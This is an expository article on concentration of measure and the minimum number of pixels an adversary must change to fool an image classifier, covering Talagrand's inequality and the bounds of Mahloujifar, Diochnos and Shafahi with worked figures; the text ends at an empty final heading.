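# Concentration of measure and the minimum number of pixels that must change to fool a classifier

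## Hamming distance, classifier errors and how sets expand

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. A sparse alteration changes only a few parts of the input, such as a few dozen pixels of a photograph, but can change each of them by any amount. One family of explanations for why adversarial examples exist comes from high-dimensional probability. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds half of the probability has almost all of the rest close to it, a property called concentration of measure. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that when inputs come from such a space and a classifier has any constant error rate, such as 1%, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. For inputs made of n independent parts, "close" means on the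 order of √n changed parts.

### Counting pixels and counting values

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, called coordinates. The whole list is a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. The Hamming distance between two inputs (L0 in much of the literature) is the number of coordinates in which they differ, regardless of the size of each difference. Changing a black pixel to very dark grey therefore counts the same as changing it to white. Faint noise over a whole image is a small change under the more familiar Euclidean distance (L2), but about as large as a change can be under Hamming distance, because it alters every coordinate.

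Changes to a colour image can be counted in two ways, because each pixel holds three values, one each for red, green and blue. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three channels has changed. Other work counts each channel value separately. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its file format, which Krizhevsky describes on the dataset's home page, stores 3,072 values per image, 1,024 for each colour. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, usually reach a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels. The theorems give answers in multiples of √n, so the square roots of these counts are useful too.

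| Colour image | Pixels | Square root | Channel values | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 3,072 | 55 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 224 | 150,528 | 388 |

As images get larger, the square root of the pixel count becomes a smaller fraction of the total. It is 32 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 3% of the image, and 224 pixels for a 224 × 224 image, or less than half a percent.

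Whether changes are counted in pixels or in channel values can matter a good deal. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats the two counts as separate problems whose results are not directly comparable, and tests its attack under both. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist a different kind of perturbation, changing up to 24 whole pixels raised the error rate to 81.0%, while changing up to 24 channel values raised it to 38.3%. A gap is expected because 24 pixels contain 72 channel values. An adversary who may change b pixels can do everything that one with b channel values can do, and nothing that one with 3b channel values cannot. A bound in one count therefore needs to be converted before it is compared with an attack result in the other.

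### The error region and its expansion

Suppose every possible input x has a true label c(x), and the classifier outputs a label h(x). For images, the true label might be the one a careful human would give. The error region E is the set of all x for which h(x) and c(x) differ. If inputs come from a distribution μ, the ordinary error rate ε is μ(E), the probability that a random input falls in E.

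Now give an adversary a budget of b changes. The adversary can push x into an error exactly when some point of E lies within distance b of x. The set of all such x is the b-expansion of E, written E_b, and it includes E itself. Mahloujifar and colleagues define the adversarial risk at budget b as the probability of this larger set:

Risk_b = μ(E_b)

The risk equals the error rate when b = 0, and it can rise quickly as b grows. For example, if all eight three-bit strings are equally likely and a classifier is wrong only on 000, its error rate is 1/8. Three more strings, 100, 010 and 001, are one change away from 000, so the risk at budget one is 4/8. It is 7/8 at budget two and 1 at budget three. The classifier still makes only one mistake, but more strings are within b changes of it. The definition requires only that a nearby error exists, and an adversary might have to search for a very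 long time to find it.

How fast risk grows depends on μ, and most of the results for Hamming distance assume a product distribution. This means the coordinates are independent but can have different distributions. For example, one might be a fair coin flip, another a biased coin flip and a third a die roll. A coordinate can also be a block of several numbers, such as a pixel's red, green and blue values. Those values can depend on one another in any way, and only the pixels have to be independent. Even this is a strong assumption for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

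### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The definition of risk above requires the classifier to misclassify the altered input x′, but not everyone defines risk that way. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions into three types by what the classifier's output on x′ must differ from.

| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example of x if |
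|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output is wrong for the altered input |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the output is no longer what it was |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the output differs from the original's true label |

The three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), and the alteration preserves the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). The second condition, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is enough to make the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. Both conditions mostly hold for an accurate classifier and small perturbations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

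The definitions give different results when the alteration changes the true label. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a handwritten 1 in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, and the adversary draws a bar across the top so that any reader would now see a 7. If the classifier outputs 7, its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original's label, so the adversary succeeds under two of the definitions. But 7 is the correct label for the altered picture, so the adversary fails under the error-region definition. If the classifier still outputs 1, the adversary succeeds only under the error-region definition. The example is plausible at the budgets in question. The picture has 784 pixels, the square root of which is 28, and 28 pixels are enough for a thin line across its full width.

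The number of changes needed to alter a classifier's prediction can also differ greatly from the number needed to produce an error. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of 100 random bits whose true label is positive only when every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the list has 20 bits, about one string in a million is positive. The learning algorithm they tested begins by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a positive training example contradicts it. With lists of 20 bits or more, the training data almost never included a positive example, so the algorithm dropped nothing. An adversary has to turn every 0 into a 1, about 50 changes, to alter that classifier's prediction on a typical string. Producing an error takes about 10 changes when the list has 20 bits, because the adversary only has to change the listed bits that are 0. The string is then truly positive,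 but the classifier still outputs "negative".

A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so its adversarial risk under the error-region definition is zero at any budget, although a perturbation that changes the true label also changes its prediction. Theorems that assume some existing error therefore do not apply to perfect classifiers, and a result that covers them must use one of the other two definitions.

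### Concentration of measure in 784 coin flips

Suppose we flip a fair coin 784 times, once for each pixel of that small picture, and write down the string of heads and tails. The expected number of heads is 392. Each flip has a variance of 1/4, and the variances of independent flips add, so the total variance is 196 and the standard deviation is √196 = 14. The number of heads could be anything from 0 to 784, but it is nearly always within a few standard deviations of 392.

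The set A contains all strings of 784 coin flips with at least 392 heads, which is slightly more than half of all strings. The distance from a string outside A to A is the number of heads it is short of 392, so a string with 380 heads is 12 flips away. A string more than 33 flips away has fewer than 359 heads, which is over two standard deviations below the mean. Fewer than 1% of strings have so few heads, so about 99% of all strings lie within 33 flips of A. By comparison, the greatest possible distance between two strings is 784, and two random strings typically differ in about 392 places.

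The effect gets stronger with length. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as one of 28 by 28. With 64 times as many coins, the standard deviation grows only eightfold, to 112, and about 260 flips out of 50,176 do the work that 33 did before. Diochnos and colleagues give the general rule for long strings of fair coins. Expanding a set from probability p to probability q takes at most about

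√n · (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / 2

flips, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability q. Going from one half to 99% costs no more than 1.17√n, which for n = 784 is again 33.

The rule covers every set, not only A. Another example is the set B of strings whose first coin shows heads, which also has probability one half. Every string in the space is either in B or one flip away from it. A is nearly the same size as B but expands much more slowly, because many of its strings are far from its boundary, while every string in B is next to the boundary. If B were a classifier's error region, an adversary could cause an error on any input with at most one change, whereas some inputs would need dozens of changes if the error region were A.

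A guarantee that holds for every classifier has to hold for the most awkward error region, so it can promise no more than the slowest set delivers. The concentration function records this worst case. In the form that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set, where the set may be any with probability at least one half:

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2 }

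A space is concentrated when α(b) becomes tiny at distances b that are small compared with the whole space. Computing α directly would mean checking every set, but for fair coins, combinatorialists have known since the 1960s that Hamming balls expand most slowly. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a fixed distance of a centre. A is the ball of strings within 392 flips of the all-heads string, so the 33 flips in the example are close to the true worst case, and α(33) is about 1%. Results like this one, which give a lower bound on how much a set of a given size must grow, are called isoperimetric inequalities.

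High dimension gives concentration only if the probability spreads out over the space in the right way. Suppose a single coin toss decides the entire string, so that it is either 784 heads or 784 tails. Each position on its own is still a fair coin, and the distance between strings has not changed. But the all-heads string alone now has probability one half, and the all-tails string, which has the other half, is 784 flips away. Here α(b) stays at one half for every budget up to 783. A classifier could label both strings and everything near them correctly, and an adversary with a budget of a few hundred flips could not fool it.

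### The dispute

Researchers disagree about what the mathematics implies for photographs, which are distributed neither like independent coin flips nor like two isolated points. Some argue that geometry makes sparse adversarial examples unavoidable. Mahloujifar and colleagues used Talagrand's inequality to prove this for imperfect classifiers on every product distribution, but left it to future work to determine whether images concentrate. Diochnos and colleagues said outright that their own theorems do not cover the distributions that generate images. Others argue that a robust classifier could exist because the images of each class may fill only a tiny part of the space (a localised distribution). The main cause may instead be the classifiers people train, whose decision boundaries may run much closer to the data than the geometry or the data requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues,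 whose experiments measure Euclidean rather than Hamming distance, still treated it as an open question in 2026 whether the main cause is geometry and data together or the architecture of neural networks.

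## Why a classifier that errs has errors nearby: product distributions

The argument that geometry makes sparse adversarial examples unavoidable is strongest for product distributions. It assumes only that the input coordinates are independent and that the classifier sometimes makes mistakes. The result holds regardless of how the classifier works, how it was trained, or which inputs it gets wrong.

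### Talagrand's inequality

The mathematics is about twenty years older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that if μ is a product distribution on n coordinates, then every set S of inputs satisfies

μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(S)

The left-hand side is the probability that a random input lies within b changes of S, so the fraction on the right is an upper bound on the probability that it lies further away. If S has probability 50%, at most 3.7% of inputs are more than 2√n changes from it, and at most 0.025% are more than 3√n. When b is small, the fraction is greater than 1 and the inequality gives no information. If S has probability 1%, this is the case for b up to about 2.15√n.

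The formula does not depend on how many values a coordinate can take, so the limit is the same for single bits as for whole pixels with 16.8 million possible colours. Talagrand wrote out the proof for coordinates that all have the same distribution, but remarked that letting the distributions differ would not make the result more general.

Mathematicians usually use the name "Talagrand's concentration inequality" for a different theorem from the same work, as *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) does. That theorem involves convex hulls, and the results on adversarial examples in this section do not depend on it.

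### The proof

Let d(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S. Talagrand bounds the average of exp(t·d(x)), where t is a positive number to be chosen at the end. The exponential gives a very large weight to distant inputs, so if the average is small, there cannot be many of them. The claim is that

average of exp(t·d(x)) ≤ exp(t²n/4) / μ(S)

The proof is by induction on the number of coordinates. Suppose a bound of the form a(t)ⁿ/μ(S) holds for n coordinates, where a(t) is a factor that each coordinate contributes, and add one more coordinate. An input is now a pair (y, ω), in which y stands for the first n coordinates and ω for the last. An adversary can get from this input to S in two ways:

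- Keep ω and change only y. The adversary then has to move y into the slice S(ω), which contains every y that forms a member of S together with this particular ω.
- Spend one change on ω, replacing it with whichever value helps most. Now y only has to reach the set B of all y that form a member of S with at least one value of ω. B contains every slice, so it is never further away, but this route costs one extra change.

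The induction hypothesis covers both routes. For a fixed ω, the average over y is at most a(t)ⁿ/μ(S(ω)) by the first and eᵗ·a(t)ⁿ/μ(B) by the second, and the smaller of the two applies. What remains is to average over ω. Write g(ω) for the ratio μ(S(ω))/μ(B), which lies between 0 and 1. The induction goes through if, for every function g with values in that range,

(average of the smaller of eᵗ and 1/g) × (average of g) ≤ a(t)

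This problem involves only one coordinate. A convexity argument shows that the worst g takes only the values 1 and e⁻ᵗ, and the worst split gives each value probability 1/2. The product then equals 1/2 + (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/4, which Talagrand takes as a(t). Since a(t) is at most exp(t²/4), n coordinates contribute a factor of at most exp(t²n/4).

The last step of the proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity can be at least K times its average on no more than a 1/K share of inputs. Applied to exp(t·d(x)), it limits the probability of a distance of b or more to exp(t²n/4 − tb)/μ(S). This bound is smallest at t = 2b/n, where it equals exp(−b²/n)/μ(S).

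At each step of the induction, the worst coordinate is one that helps the adversary half the time, like a fair coin. Fair coins are also close to the worst case for the whole inequality.

### Earlier proofs and the average distance

Others had proved versions of this result before Talagrand. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite Amir and Milman's 1980 work and Milman and Schechtman's 1986 book. Talagrand credits the book with a proof for special cases that carries over word for word to all product distributions. Milman and Schechtman also developed the martingale method, in which one reveals the coordinates of a random input one at a time and tracks how the expected value of a function f changes. If altering a single coordinate changes f by at most 1, revealing each coordinate changes the expected value by at most 1, and these changes largely cancel out.

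By McDiarmid's inequality, such a function falls b or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for rising b or more above it. Zhao points out in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* that the condition on f is the same as being 1-Lipschitz for Hamming distance, meaning that the values of f at two inputs differ by at most the distance between them. The distance to a fixed set has this property, since changing one coordinate of an input changes its distance to the set by at most one.

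Mahloujifar and colleagues used this fact for a very short proof about averages. Let a be the average distance from a random input to a set of probability ε. Every member of the set is at distance zero, which is a below the average. McDiarmid's inequality says that this happens with probability at most exp(−2a²/n), so ε cannot be larger than that, and rearranging gives

a ≤ √(n·ln(1/ε)/2)

For an error rate of 1%, the average input is therefore at most 1.52√n changes from an error. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality, this time above the mean, covers all but a share γ of the inputs. They lie within

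b = √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ))

Talagrand also derived this formula by refining his induction, and noted that it exactly matches the best bound from martingales. The formula is never worse than the first form of his inequality, and the two give the same bound when ε = γ.

### From a 1% error rate to almost every input

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies to every concentrated space, and its proof uses only the concentration function α. But α describes only sets with at least half of the probability, and a reasonable classifier's error region E is much smaller, so the proof has two steps.

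The first step shows that expanding the error set E by a budget b₁ covers more than half of the space, if b₁ is large enough that α(b₁) is less than the error rate ε. Suppose the expansion had a probability of at most one half. The inputs outside it, which are safe at this budget, would then have a probability of at least one half, so by concentration, expanding this safe set by b₁ would leave out a probability of at most α(b₁). E has probability ε, which is larger, so the expanded safe set would contain part of E. Some error would then be within b₁ changes of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of "safe".

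The second step applies concentration directly to the set of inputs within b₁ changes of an error, since this set contains more than half of all inputs. If α(b₂) is at most γ, all but a share γ of the inputs are within b₂ further changes of this set, so the total budget is b₁ + b₂.

For a product distribution, Talagrand's inequality gives α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/n). Going from an error rate of 1% to an adversarial risk of 99% then takes two steps of 2.30√n changes each, or 4.60√n in all. Mahloujifar and colleagues' statement of the result for spaces with this kind of concentration function puts both logarithms under a single square root, which would give only 3.26√n. Their proof does not support this smaller figure, because it adds b₁ and b₂, and the sum of two square roots is larger than the square root of the sum. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and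 Mahmoody, 2019) states the result with two separate roots.

The slip does no harm for product distributions, where an even smaller budget is enough. Talagrand's inequality holds for sets of any size, so there is no need to stop halfway. Taking S to be the error region itself gives

b = √(n·ln(1/(εγ)))

With ε and γ both at 1%, this is 3.03√n. The table applies it to three image sizes, with each pixel as a coordinate. The smallest size is that of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The rows for fair coins use a sharper theorem that holds only when each coordinate is a fair coin flip.

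| Changes needed when the error rate is 1% | Rule | MNIST, 28 × 28 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach 99% risk, any product distribution | 3.03√n | 85 | 97 | 680 |
| To reach 99% risk, fair coins | 2.33√n | 65 | 74 | 521 |
| On average, any product distribution | 1.52√n | 42 | 49 | 340 |
| On average, fair coins | 1.17√n | 33 | 37 | 262 |

The 85 pixels are 11% of an MNIST image, while 680 pixels are 1.4% of the largest image. These are upper limits on how many pixels an adversary must change when the input's pixels are independent.

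The choice of coordinate affects both the limit and the independence assumption. If each channel value of a CIFAR-10 image is a coordinate, n is 3,072 and the limit is 168 channel values, but the three values within a pixel must also be independent. If each pixel is a coordinate, its three values can depend on each other. The limit is then 97 pixels, but the adversary may have to change all three values in each, up to 291 in total.

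The proof doesn't require E to be a set of errors, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that it could be any undesired event. Suppose the inputs are 32 × 32 images with independent pixels, and a classifier labels a tenth of them "cat". Then 99% of inputs are within 83 pixels of one that it labels "cat", whether or not that label is correct. The same reasoning can apply to classifiers that make no errors, though it needs different assumptions for the classes of real images.

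### Why no general theorem can guarantee a one-pixel attack

A better proof might lower 3.03√n, but not by much, because of Harper's theorem of 1966, which implies that Hamming balls expand most slowly under fair coin flips. Diochnos and colleagues used the theorem to prove a lower bound on a classifier's adversarial risk. If a Hamming ball has the same probability as the error region, the adversarial risk at budget b is at least the probability of that ball after its radius is increased by b. Their proof adds one change at a time, using a version of Harper's theorem by Nigmatullin that gives the smallest number of new strings one more change can bring within reach. Hamming balls add exactly that number.

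This guarantee is the best possible for fair coins because an error region can itself be a Hamming ball. Suppose a classifier for the earlier 784 coin flips, one for each pixel of a small black-and-white picture, is wrong exactly when there are 425 heads or more. That happens for about 1% of strings. To cause an error, an adversary has to turn tails into heads until there are 425, which takes 33 changes from a typical string with 392 heads. About 99% of strings have at least 360 heads, so the adversary must be allowed up to 65 changes to reach 99% risk.

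An adversary who can make one change can exploit only the strings that already have 424 heads, which raises the risk from about 1.0% to about 1.2%. Ten changes raise it to only about 5%. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture with the same kind of error region, a single change adds about 0.02 percentage points. A theorem that covers every classifier therefore cannot guarantee that one-pixel or even ten-pixel attacks work on most inputs. If a real classifier fails after a handful of changes, its error rate and the number of pixels are not enough to explain why.

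The same example works for colour images with independent pixels. Call a pixel bright if its brightness is above the median for that position, and suppose that the classifier is wrong whenever enough pixels are bright. Each pixel is then bright with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The adversary can change a pixel to any colour, but each change adds at most one bright pixel, so the minimum budget is again about 2.33√n, or 74 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image and 521 for a 224 × 224 image.

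For large n, the best constant that holds for all product distributions must therefore lie between 2.33 and 3.03. Talagrand expected fair coins to be the worst case but did not prove it. He did show that biased coins help the adversary. For long enough strings of coins that land heads with probability p, the main term of his bound is √(4p(1−p)) times its value for fair coins. If a tenth of the pixels are white on average, the main term is 40% smaller. The bound also has a correction term with an unspecified constant, so it gives no reliable number for images as small as those in MNIST.

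Diochnos and colleagues give two sets of constants for fair coins and an error rate of 1%, and recalculation confirms both. They find that, as n grows without limit, fewer than 2.34√n bit changes are enough to raise the risk to 99%, and fewer than 1.17√n are enough to raise it to 50%. The exact values are 2.326√n and 1.163√n. Their direct calculations for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits give about the same constants. They also put the average number of changes needed at less than 1.17√n, and the exact value is 1.169√n. Their printed formula for this average is missing a minus sign, but the derivation shows where it belongs.

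Their second set of bounds holds for every n but is looser, at 3.04√n for 99% risk, 1.52√n for 50% and 1.53√n on average. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a simple exponential bound on the probability that a sum of coin flips lands far from its mean. The 3.04 is Talagrand's 3.03 rounded differently. Extending the result from fair coins to all product distributions therefore gives a bound no looser than this one, and about 30% looser than the exact one.

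Error regions can also be far easier to reach than a Hamming ball. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when seven particular coins all land heads. Its error rate is 1 in 128, just under 1%, yet every string is within seven changes of an error and the average string is 3.5 changes away. The classifier with the ball-shaped region makes slightly more errors, but fooling it takes nearly ten times as many changes on average. The error rate and the dimension alone don't determine where in this range a classifier falls.

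### Making fewer errors

Making a classifier more accurate does little to protect it, because the limit on the number of pixel changes grows very slowly as errors become rarer. For CIFAR-10-sized images with independent pixels, the limit for reaching 99% risk is 97 pixels at an error rate of 1%, 117 at one in 10,000, and 133 at one in a million.

The calculation can also start from the robustness that a designer wants. If the adversarial risk at budget b is to stay below one half, Talagrand's inequality requires

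ε ≤ 2·exp(−b²/n)

Suppose the classifier should tolerate changes to 10% of the pixels. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, b is then about 102 and the exponent is −10.24, so the classifier may make at most about one error in 14,000 images. The sharper formula with two square roots lowers this limit to about one in 840,000.

The same target is much harder to meet for larger images, because the exponent is proportional to n when b is a fixed fraction of n. With a target of 10% of the pixels, the lenient formula allows about one error in 1,270 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and about one in 10²¹⁷ for an image of 224 by 224. No test could confirm an error rate that low. The limit depends heavily on the target, however. If a classifier for the larger image only has to tolerate changes to 1% of the pixels, or about 500, the formula allows an error rate of up to 1.3%.

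### How many examples would it take to learn that well?

A learner usually has to see more examples to reduce its errors, and there are limits to how much this helps. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied these limits in the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives m random inputs with their true labels and must, with a stated probability, produce a classifier whose risk is below a stated level. They used adversarial risk as the measure of risk.

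The argument starts from two possible labelling rules that differ on about 1/(100m) of inputs. With m examples, the learner has at least a 99% chance of seeing none of the inputs on which the rules differ, and then it cannot tell which rule is true. On each of those inputs, its classifier must be wrong under at least one of the two rules, so under one of the rules it errs on at least half of them. Its error rate under that rule is therefore on the order of 1/m.

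Because of concentration, a set of errors with probability 1/m expands to nearly the whole space with a budget on the order of √(n·ln m). To withstand a budget of b, the learner therefore needs at least 2^(c·b²/n) examples, where c is a positive constant. This holds even if the learner only has to reduce the adversarial risk to 90% and succeed slightly more than half of the time. If the classifier has to withstand every budget that grows more slowly than n, the number of examples must grow exponentially with n. Even for budgets that exceed √n only by a factor of a power of log n, the number of examples must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

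How much this lower bound matters depends heavily on image size. Tolerating changes to 10% of a 224 × 224 image would take more than 10²¹⁵ examples under the lenient formula, provided that the set of possible labelling rules contains pairs that differ on a small enough share of inputs. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the bound is not much of an obstacle, because even the sharper formula gives a minimum of only about 4,200 examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

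The bound also depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues note that earlier studies used the corrupted-instance definition and found that robust learning, where it is possible, needs only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning. Those studies compared the learner with the best robust classifier available, which might be poor. Under the error-region definition, the true labelling rule is always a perfectly robust classifier, and the difficulty is finding it from a limited number of examples.

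More data does not help if the adversary can also interfere with the training set. Diochnos and colleagues consider an adversary who deletes a small fraction of the examples before training and changes the test input afterwards. If the adversary deletes every example on which two similar rules differ, the learner cannot tell which rule is correct, however large the original training set was. The learner's error rate is then about as large as the deleted fraction, and changing about √n pixels, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to cause an error on nearly every test input.

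Diochnos and colleagues left open how large the budget must be before the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial. For some simple rules, that budget is far below √n. One example is monotone conjunctions, which require every bit on a list to equal 1. When the bits are fair coin flips, a learner of these rules with a polynomial number of examples can withstand budgets on the order of log n, but not larger ones.

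The length of the list explains why. If the list is short, on the order of log n bits, positive strings are common enough for the learner to see many of them. A bit that is not on the list is 0 in about half of these strings, so the learner soon identifies the list exactly and makes no errors. If the list is several times longer than the budget, the learner can label everything negative. It then errs only on positive strings, and turning a typical string into one of these takes more changes than the budget allows. If the budget grows faster than log n, some lists between these lengths are too long for the learner to see any positive strings but short enough for the adversary to change all their 0s to 1s.

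Suppose the strings have 784 bits and the list contains 30 of them. Only about one string in a billion is positive, so a million training examples will almost certainly include none. A learner that labels everything negative is wrong only on the positive strings. Yet a random string has on average only 15 zeros among the listed bits, and an adversary who knows the list needs at most 20 changes to reach an error for 98% of strings. Talagrand's inequality, which uses only the error rate, gives an upper limit of about 130 changes.

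## Why even a classifier without errors is exposed: classes with bounded density

A classifier that makes no errors has an empty error region, so there is nothing to expand. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) therefore expand a different set. To study attacks on cat images, for example, they expand the set of all inputs that the classifier labels as something other than "cat", which exists however accurate the classifier is. Their theorem also allows the pixels within a class to depend on one another, but it requires the images of a class to spread over enough of the space.

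### The cube and the density bound

Suppose an input has n coordinates, each a number from 0 to 1, such as the brightness of a pixel. The possible inputs then form an n-dimensional cube with volume 1. If an input is random noise, with every coordinate drawn independently and uniformly, the chance that it lands in a given part of the cube equals the volume of that part.

Cat images are distributed differently from random noise. The density of the class "cat" at a point is how many times as likely a cat image is to fall near that point as random noise is. The density bound U is the highest value of this ratio. U would be 1, its lowest possible value, if cat images filled the whole cube evenly, and 1,000 if they evenly filled a thousandth of it.

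The classifier must label every point in the cube, including points that look like static to a person. The theorem applies to any class whose label takes up at most half of the cube's volume. At most one label can take up more than half, so with ten classes, at least nine qualify.

### The proof

Let R be the region that the classifier labels "cat", and let Q be the rest of the cube.

- R has a volume of at most 1/2, so Q has a volume of at least 1/2.
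- The coordinates of uniform noise are independent, so Talagrand's inequality applies to volumes. The points more than b changes away from Q have a total volume of at most exp(−b²/n) divided by the volume of Q, which is no more than 2·exp(−b²/n).
- A cat image is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no set of b changes leads to another label. All safe images are therefore more than b changes away from Q.
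- The density of cat images never exceeds U, so the probability that a random cat image falls in a region is at most U times the region's volume.

The share of cat images that are safe is therefore at most 2U·exp(−b²/n). With probability at least

1 − 2U·exp(−b²/n)

the classifier mislabels a random cat image, or an adversary can flip its label with at most b changes that keep every coordinate between 0 and 1. This is Theorem 3 of Shafahi and colleagues. Their appendix puts U into the bound on the safe volume and then multiplies by U again, but the theorem itself correctly includes it only once.

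The proof uses neither the classifier's error rate nor any fact about how the pixels of cat images relate to each other. It requires independent coordinates only for the uniform noise used to measure volume.

The argument also works if a label takes up more than half of the cube. For a label with share f, the factor 2 becomes 1/(1−f), which is 100 when f = 99%. This factor is inside a logarithm, so the budget increases only moderately.

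The theorem also applies when each pixel of a colour image counts as one coordinate, because Talagrand's inequality allows a coordinate to be a block of three channel values. Then n is the number of pixels, while U is still the density over all the channel values.

### From density to a number of pixels

To leave at most a share γ of the class safe, it is enough to allow

b = √(n·ln(2U/γ))

changes. With U = 1 and γ = 1%, this is 2.30√n. The guaranteed probability is positive only if b is greater than √(n·ln 2U), so below this threshold the theorem gives no information. The table counts whole pixels.

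| Density bound U | 32 × 32: first budget with any guarantee | 32 × 32: budget for 99% | 224 × 224: first budget with any guarantee | 224 × 224: budget for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 74 | 187 | 516 |
| 2 | 38 | 79 | 264 | 549 |
| 10 | 56 | 89 | 388 | 618 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 112 | 618 | 783 |
| 1,000,000 | 122 | 140 | 854 | 980 |

The first row is a limiting case in which no classifier can be accurate. If U = 1, cat images have the same distribution as random noise, so a classifier that labels at most half of the cube "cat" gets at least half of them wrong. If it labels all cat images correctly, they fit into half of the volume, so U must be at least 2. Ten classes of equal size that evenly fill the cube without overlapping each have U = 10.

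The sharper form of Talagrand's inequality lowers these budgets to √(n/2)·(√ln 2 + √ln(U/γ)), which is 2.11√n instead of 2.30√n when U = 1. The reduction approaches 29% as U grows.

An adversary may also want a particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the geometric argument to these targeted attacks under Euclidean distance, and concluded that the extra distortion becomes negligible as the dimension grows. The same reasoning works for Hamming distance if the set to expand is the region with the desired label. In the example with ten classes, if that region takes up a tenth of the cube, the budget for 99% rises from 89 pixels to 98 for a 32 × 32 image.

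Because U appears inside a logarithm, making a class a million times denser less than doubles the budget for 99%. But U can be extremely large even for classes that look almost like noise. Suppose the pixels of a greyscale class are independent and uniform over all but the top 1% of the brightness range. Each pixel multiplies the density by 1/0.99, so U is about 10²¹⁹ for a 224 × 224 image. The theorem then gives no information about budgets below 5,034 pixels, or 10% of the image.

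### Why Hamming distance needed its own lemma

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a theorem for distances based on p-norms. A p-norm raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2. Their proof starts with random vectors whose coordinates follow a normal distribution, because mathematicians know exactly which sets expand most slowly there. A function that squeezes each coordinate into the range from 0 to 1 turns these vectors into uniform points of the cube. It also shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), so the guarantee carries over. (The Euclidean bound they print has 2π in the exponent where the proof gives π, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

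For p below 2, the proof converts Euclidean distance into the p-norm, which weakens the bound by a factor of n^(1/p − 1/2). This factor grows without limit as p approaches 0. Suppose the adversary's budget is just enough to change k pixels from black to white. Up to a constant, the bound is useful only once k reaches n^(1 − p/2). For a 224 × 224 image, that is 224 pixels at p = 1, about 3,350 at p = 1/2 and about 29,200 at p = 1/10. In the limit, the bound is useful only if the adversary can change the whole image, because a short Euclidean move usually alters every coordinate.

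The separate lemma for small p is based on Talagrand's induction, which adds one coordinate at a time. On the unit cube, a single coordinate can change by at most 1, and raising that change to a power p keeps it at most 1. Replacing the newest coordinate therefore adds at most 1 to the total. This gives a bound on the order of √n for Hamming distance. The lemma is slightly looser than the first method for large p.

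### When only one vulnerable image has to exist

The density bound can be huge because of a small cluster of images, even if the rest of the class is widely spread. Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers such classes, but guarantees only that at least one possible image of the class is vulnerable. Instead of U, it uses the volume V of the class's support, the set of points where its density is above zero. If the classifier gives the class less than half of the cube, a vulnerable image exists whenever

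V ≥ exp(−2·(b − √(n·ln 2/2))²/n)

and b is at least √(n·ln 2/2), or about 0.59√n.

This time the proof expands the class itself. Under the condition on V, the sharper form of Talagrand's inequality shows that the b-expansion of the support takes up at least half of the cube. The points labeled "cat" take up less than half, so the expansion must contain a point with another label, at most b changes from a possible cat image.

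With a budget of 10% of the pixels, the theorem requires a class to fill only about 1.4 millionths of the cube for a 32 × 32 image, where the budget is 102 pixels, and about 10⁻⁴¹³ of it for a 224 × 224 image. The condition is still demanding, because volume shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. If the support of a greyscale class is a box with equal sides, the sides must be at least about 0.99 long for the smaller image and 0.98 for the larger one. The guarantee is also weak for the clustered classes that motivate it. If 99.9% of the images belong to the cluster, the vulnerable image may be one of the remaining 0.1%.

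### Ways out

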